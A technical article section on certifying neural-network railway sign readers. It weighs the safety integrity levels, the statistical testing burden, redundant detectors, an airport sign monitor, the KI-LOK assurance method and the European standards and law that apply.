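Proofs of stability are most useful for overlooked signs, which the checker cannot catch. The competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes a small version of YOLO with a property of this kind: at least one box must still report the same object with sufficient confidence under any permitted change to the image. The network takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of YOLO with a much smaller one to make verification manageable. The property also covers only faint changes, which excludes stickers.

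If the controller calculates the guarantee while the train is moving, the checker can't confirm it without running the network, perhaps thousands of times, which would make the network part of the trusted base. If the checker instead accepts the controller's figure, a faulty or hostile controller can report a false one. The locomotive would then lose the extra protection but keep the geometric test. Engineers could avoid this problem by completing the proofs before the locomotive enters service, but those proofs would cover only images close to the ones they had chosen.

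## Railway error limits and the route to approval

Tolerable hazard rates are expressed as dangerous failures per hour, but the sign checker's tests measured shares of detections. Converting one into the other requires figures that nobody has published, such as how often a network misreads a stop sign in an hour of shunting. Under the simple assumptions below, the tested prototype does not meet even the most lenient limit.

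### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a rating from 1 to 4 of how reliable a safety function has to be. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the range of tolerable hazard rates for each level. The last column converts each upper limit into years of continuous operation.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | At least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,400 years |
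| SIL 3 | At least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,140 years |
| SIL 2 | At least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | One in 114 years |
| SIL 1 | At least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 years |

The limits apply to each function separately. For example, the Copenhagen metro's interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4, while its door control is SIL 3. The level also determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software, so a low failure rate in tests is not enough.

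### Which level would sign reading need?

The published targets mostly concern obstacle detection and differ widely. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note from the French rail safety authority, treats signal reading by a driverless train as a direct safety function because no person checks the result. For electronic systems, an EU regulation sets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour if a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and 10⁻⁷ if it could cause a less severe "critical" one. Applicants may use a looser target if they show that it maintains the country's existing level of safety.

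*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, for slow driverless freight trains because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews other proposals. One analysis of automated driving functions resulted in SIL 1 for some and, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German project safe.trAIn, which is preparing the safety argument for a driverless regional train, considers a 1% chance of failure on demand appropriate.

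A demand is an occasion on which the train needs the function. If a train meets two obstacles a day, as Gleirscher and colleagues assume, a 1% failure rate per demand means 0.01 × 2/24 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ missed obstacles per hour, more than 8,000 times the limit they use. A different number of obstacles, or another safeguard behind the detector, would change this result, but probably not enough to bring the rate within the limit.

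The error rate of human drivers is another possible benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite a simple estimate of one human error per 1,000 hours, but also studies in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Drivers probably read signs much more reliably than they avoid obstacles, because signs stand in expected places and shunting is slow. The low figure for obstacles would therefore not justify a sign classifier that misses stop signs.

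Low speeds and few people on board could justify a looser limit for shunting than for a main line, but a locomotive that passes an Sh0 (stop) sign can hit an occupied passenger train. A risk analysis of the particular yard and its other safeguards would have to determine the safety integrity level (SIL). The calculations below use the upper limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, and compare it with the looser limits.

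### From detections to hours

In the 2025 test, the checker accepted 2 of 30,619 false positives:

2 / 30,619 ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ acceptances per false positive

To get an hourly rate, we need to multiply this by the number of dangerous false positives per hour, such as stop discs that the network reports as Sh1. Nobody has measured that number in a yard. If it were one per hour, the result would be

1 × 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous acceptances per hour

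or about one in 15,000 hours. This is 6.5 times the upper limit of SIL 1 and 6,500 times that of SIL 4. To stay below 10⁻⁸, the network could make no more than one dangerous false positive in about 6,500 hours, which is nine months of continuous running. For the SIL 3 limit, it could make one every 27 days. The checker would greatly reduce the demands on the network, but the network would still have to be very good.

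A rate calculated from two events is also uncertain. Even if the false positives had been independent, the 95% upper limit would be about 6.3 events, which would roughly triple the rate. They were not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A moving train's camera also takes many pictures of each sign. If the network misread a disc in 50 successive pictures and the checker's errors were independent, the chance that the checker accepted at least one misreading would be about 0.3%, or 50 times the 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance for a single picture. The chance would stay near 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ if the pictures were so alike that the checker gave the same result for all 50. The steering system could require several acceptances in a row, but it would then miss more genuine signs.

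Missed stop signs are a much bigger problem. The checker refused between 9% and 19% of correct detections, depending on the network. Suppose it refuses stop signs at the same rate, and the locomotive meets one stop sign an hour and has one chance to read it. The checker alone would then cause 0.09 to 0.19 missed stop signs per hour, at least 9,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1. If a map caught all but one in 1,000 of these, the rate would still be 9 to 19 times that limit, not counting the signs the network missed.

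Ten independent chances to read a sign would reduce 0.19 to 0.19¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸. But successive pictures of one sign are very similar, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Three hundred million hours

The direct way to demonstrate a low failure rate is to run the system and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). To rule out a rate of λ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

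e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = ln 20 ≈ 3 and N ≈ 3/λ

By the statisticians' rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours of operation without a failure. For λ = 10⁻⁸, that is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. A thousand locomotives running day and night would need 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, and a change to the neural network would normally restart the count. SIL 1 is within reach because it requires only 300,000 hours, which 100 locomotives could complete in about four months.

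Computers can process images much faster than locomotives can meet signs. A locomotive that met ten signs an hour would have 3 billion encounters in 300 million hours. One machine could run the smallest network and the checker on that many single-sign images in about three months, at the speeds Roßbach and Leuschel report.

But 3 billion generated images would not be 3 billion independent encounters. With ten original sign pictures and the alterations used in the tests, each version of a sign would appear about 700,000 times on different backgrounds. The rule of three also requires each kind of case to occur as often in the test as in service. The generator never tilts a disc or hides part of it behind a wagon, so its images could not show how often those cases cause a failure, however many there were.

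Hunter, McDermid and Burton warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) that average performance can hide rare situations in which a system consistently does badly. Suppose low sun makes a particular stop sign unreadable for one hour in 10,000, and the locomotive passes the sign in each such hour. If nothing else stops the locomotive, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, however well the system works the rest of the time.

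*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which uses safe.trAIn's track detector as its example, also lists problems with synthetic data, wrong labels and lack of robustness among the especially critical concerns. EPSF asks how many tests an applicant would need for a given safety target but does not answer the question.

### Several detectors at once

Gleirscher and colleagues propose to meet the limit by combining detectors that are individually much less reliable. Their basic module has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module reports one. The complete system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

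They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the errors are independent, the chance that both channels of a module miss the same obstacle is

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

and the chance that all three modules miss it is 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. With two obstacles a day, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 1/300 of their limit of 10⁻⁷. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs). Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a combined detector can meet the SIL 3 limit.

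This approach is attractive because testers can show a 4% error rate with hundreds of independent examples instead of billions. But the calculation is valid only if the six channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 1,000 is so hard to see that every channel misses it, perhaps a person in dark clothes at night, the hazard rate is at least 0.001 × 2/24 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is about 240,000 times the calculated value and well above the SIL 1 limit.

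The system would meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ only if such shared blind spots affected fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint failure. Redundancy removes the need for huge tests of each channel, but showing that the channels fail independently is a similar burden.

As a shortcut, Gleirscher and colleagues propose identifying the pixels in each test image that mattered most to each channel's answer, then testing statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers must retrain or redesign the network. This test might reveal channels that work in the same way, but two channels can rely on different parts of a picture and still both fail because the whole obstacle is too dark. The paper describes the test but does not apply it to a real pair of channels.

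Extra channels also cause extra stops. If each of the six channels falsely reported an obstacle in 1% of cases, independently of the others, at least one would do so and make the train brake in about 6% of cases.

The sign prototype also pairs a neural network with conventional image processing, but the two cannot vote like the channels in Gleirscher and colleagues' module, where one channel is enough to report danger. Both must accept an Sh1 before it counts, which is safe for a proceed sign. Both must also accept an Sh0, so the prototype misses a stop sign if either one rejects it.

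The tests of the sign checker measured directly how often it accepts the network's errors. Unlike the redundancy calculation, the result of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ therefore does not assume that the checker and the network fail independently. The weakness of the tests is that they used artificial images.

### An airport sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues applied a related design to aviation. Their system finds and classifies airport signs in images from an aircraft's forward-facing camera. Two different networks process each image, and a conventional monitor compares their outputs. If the classes differ or the bounding boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

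The researchers tried to make the two networks fail differently. One is a YOLOv2 detector in MATLAB, and the other is a Faster R-CNN in Python, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Different people developed them, and each uses training and test images from a different flight simulator, because shared data can cause shared errors.

The overlap threshold is an intersection over union of 0.32, chosen to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass. The monitor therefore mainly checks that both networks have found the same sign, and is a much weaker check on how accurately they have located it.

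| | Train sign checker | Airport sign monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a sign | Two pale shapes at the right angle | A second network's agreement |
| Adding a class of sign | New geometric rules | Retraining both networks |
| Error it cannot catch | A wrong object that fits the rules | The same mistake by both networks |
| Sign that the main network misses | No output | No valid output |

The airport monitor is easier to extend to new signs than the train sign checker, but its approval is weaker evidence that a detection is correct, because nobody can list the images on which its two networks will make the same mistake. The sign checker's designer can state in advance which shapes it will accept. The paper reports how often the boxes agreed but not how many wrong detections the monitor caught, so the monitor's error rate cannot be compared with the sign checker's.

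The system aims for Design Assurance Level C, the middle of aviation's five-level scale, where A is the strictest. The researchers examined 23 of the objectives for that level. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network models instead of the final code, and justified five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. Those five include objectives on traceability and test coverage that a neural network cannot meet in the usual way.

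Level C applies to a version that warns the pilots or applies the brakes in a hazardous situation. A version that steered the aircraft by itself would need level B or A, which the researchers left for future work. A driverless locomotive corresponds to that harder version. The case study shows that a monitor can fill gaps in a certification argument, but only for a function that operates with pilots on board.

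### The KI-LOK assurance method

In KI-LOK, the Düsseldorf group and the company neurocat also worked out how a complete argument for an AI component might look. The result would be part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Leuschel and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Define the operating domain, the conditions in which the component has to work. The definition is a formal list of objects and circumstances, with information on how likely they are.
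2. Generate varied test scenes in a 3D simulation, covering track layout, weather and surrounding objects.
3. Evaluate the component alone and as part of the whole system. This includes deliberate attacks on its input and a formal model of the system.
4. Monitor the component while it runs. Certified control belongs here.
5. If the result is not safe enough, narrow the operating domain or improve the component with more data.

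The method estimates how often the AI will make errors in service, for use in the rest of the safety case. Leuschel and colleagues state that this estimate requires representative test data. The checker does not remove this requirement, because its rates of false acceptance and false rejection come from the same kind of test.

The first step could use the checker's limits. For example, the operating domain for shunting signs might require every disc to lean by less than 18 degrees, the prototype's angle tolerance, and to appear at a minimum size in the image. Track inspectors could measure each disc's lean as part of maintenance, and the railway could straighten those outside the limit. Dirt, glare and parked wagons would be harder to control, and the locomotive would need a way to detect when it had left its operating domain.

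Thomas and Conrad describe a refinement that divides the operating domain into many small parts, each with its own requirements and tests. One part might be an Sh0 sign at dusk, in rain, 20 to 30 metres away. Separate results for each part would expose a weakness that an average hides, but every added condition multiplies the number of parts and the images needed to test them.

In the safety case, the checker could support a claim such as "the system rarely accepts a false proceed sign". The claim "the system notices every stop sign" would need other evidence, from the network's tests, the map and the steering rules. These parts have to be evaluated together, because the checker made the train less safe in one simulation.

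### Standards written for other software

European railway standards assume that engineers write down what a program must do and then show that the code does it. EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, mentions AI but, according to Thomas and Conrad, gives no guidance on when or how to use it. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) also cites the finding that the European standards offer no concrete path for machine learning in train control.

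Two ordinary requirements for software suit neural networks poorly. Engineers must be able to trace each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can say which of a network's millions of numbers enable it to recognise an Sh0. Engineers must also show that their tests have exercised the code, which can reveal forgotten branches in conventional software. A network repeats the same arithmetic for every image, so a single random picture may exercise nearly all of its code without showing that it can read a sign.

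The sign checker fits these requirements much better. Each of its comparisons corresponds to one of six written conditions, and testers can choose outlines that make each one succeed or fail. Developers would still have to replace or justify the Python prototype and its OpenCV routines. They could then seek a high level for the checker and a low one for the network, provided the rest of the system prevented accidents when the network missed a sign.

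Thomas and Conrad include pairing a learned component with a conventional checker among the measures that could make a whole system safer than its network. However, Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against a network's systematic errors. Their design therefore could not gain approval under the European standards alone.

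Peleska and colleagues turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for remaining errors from imperfect machine learning but sets no numerical limits of its own. They conclude that driverless freight trains are certifiable today if engineers use UL 4600 and a related car standard alongside the railway standards. In 2023, however, Roßbach and Leuschel considered full certification under UL 4600 not yet achievable. The disagreement is partly about what "certifiable" means. Peleska and colleagues argue that a suitable framework exists, but an applicant would also need the evidence it requires and an authority willing to accept that evidence.

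ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, is closer to the idea of certified control. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it acknowledges that code coverage does not work for AI and recommends protective architectures and runtime monitoring. It offers guidance rather than requirements that a product can be assessed against. A more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development when they wrote in 2026.

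Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also write that many railway uses of AI are "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, which imposes strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. But the Act affects trains less directly, because Section B of its Annex I lists the EU's rail interoperability directive, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems related to products covered by that directive from most of the Act's own rules. Article 106 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rail rules about AI safety components. A sign reader could therefore count as high-risk, but most of its maker's duties would come from railway law.

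### What the French authority would ask

EPSF stresses that an authority approves a whole vehicle, not the AI inside it. An applicant can justify a risk by following accepted rules, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Accepted rules for machine learning do not exist yet, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. The applicant therefore has to estimate the risk explicitly, which raises the problems with hourly rates described above.

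The authority's working group admits it has no expertise in machine learning and presents its note as a contribution to debate. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues later set out the authority's position for an international audience in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. They find it hard to imagine a formal proof of a learned component's accuracy and assume a safety demonstration will be partly statistical. Their four requirements suit the sign checker to different degrees.

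| Requirement | The sign checker's position |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate the accuracy of the output in a stated area of use | Tests on artificial images only, without separate results for each sign |
| Monitor that accuracy over time | A rising share of refusals could be a warning, but nobody has proposed a procedure |
| Reproduce what happened in an accident | Stored certificates would allow an exact replay of each check |
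| Give people the skills and tools to examine the output | An investigator could see which condition failed |

A complete certificate contains the image, the box and the claimed class, so an investigator could repeat the check and get the same answer. This is an advantage over a network that returns only a score. But a missed sign produces no certificate, so the train would also have to record its camera images and keep the exact version of the network that was running.

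EPSF uses an example to explain why overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a train brakes for people, animals, trees and rocks, but speeds up to get away from smoke. Confusing a tree with a rock doesn't matter because the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. For shunting signs, an authority would similarly need separate rates for missed Sh0 signs and for false Sh1 and Wn7 signs, which the published totals do not give.

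### Outside safety functions for now

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom wrote in 2026 that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, such as in maintenance, where a network can help find faults in track circuits and points machines. They added that typical accuracies of 80% to 99% fall far short of the SIL limits.

Recent work fits this description. KI-LOK ended in 2024 with a demonstrator at the InnoTrans trade fair, not a locomotive in service. Thomas and Conrad's 2025 review treats perception for driverless trains as a subject of current research. Automatic metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, but they are not counterexamples, because they get their instructions from equipment on the track and need no neural network to read signs. But the Alstom paper does not survey operators worldwide, so it cannot rule out an exception.

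Driver assistance would be an easier first use for a sign reader. KI-LOK's obstacle detection case study was conceived as a driver assistance system. A driver could overrule a false Sh1, and a refused detection would matter less because the driver can also see the disc. But EPSF warns that people cannot critically examine a warning that never appears. If drivers came to rely on the system to announce every stop sign, a missed Sh0 would be dangerous again.
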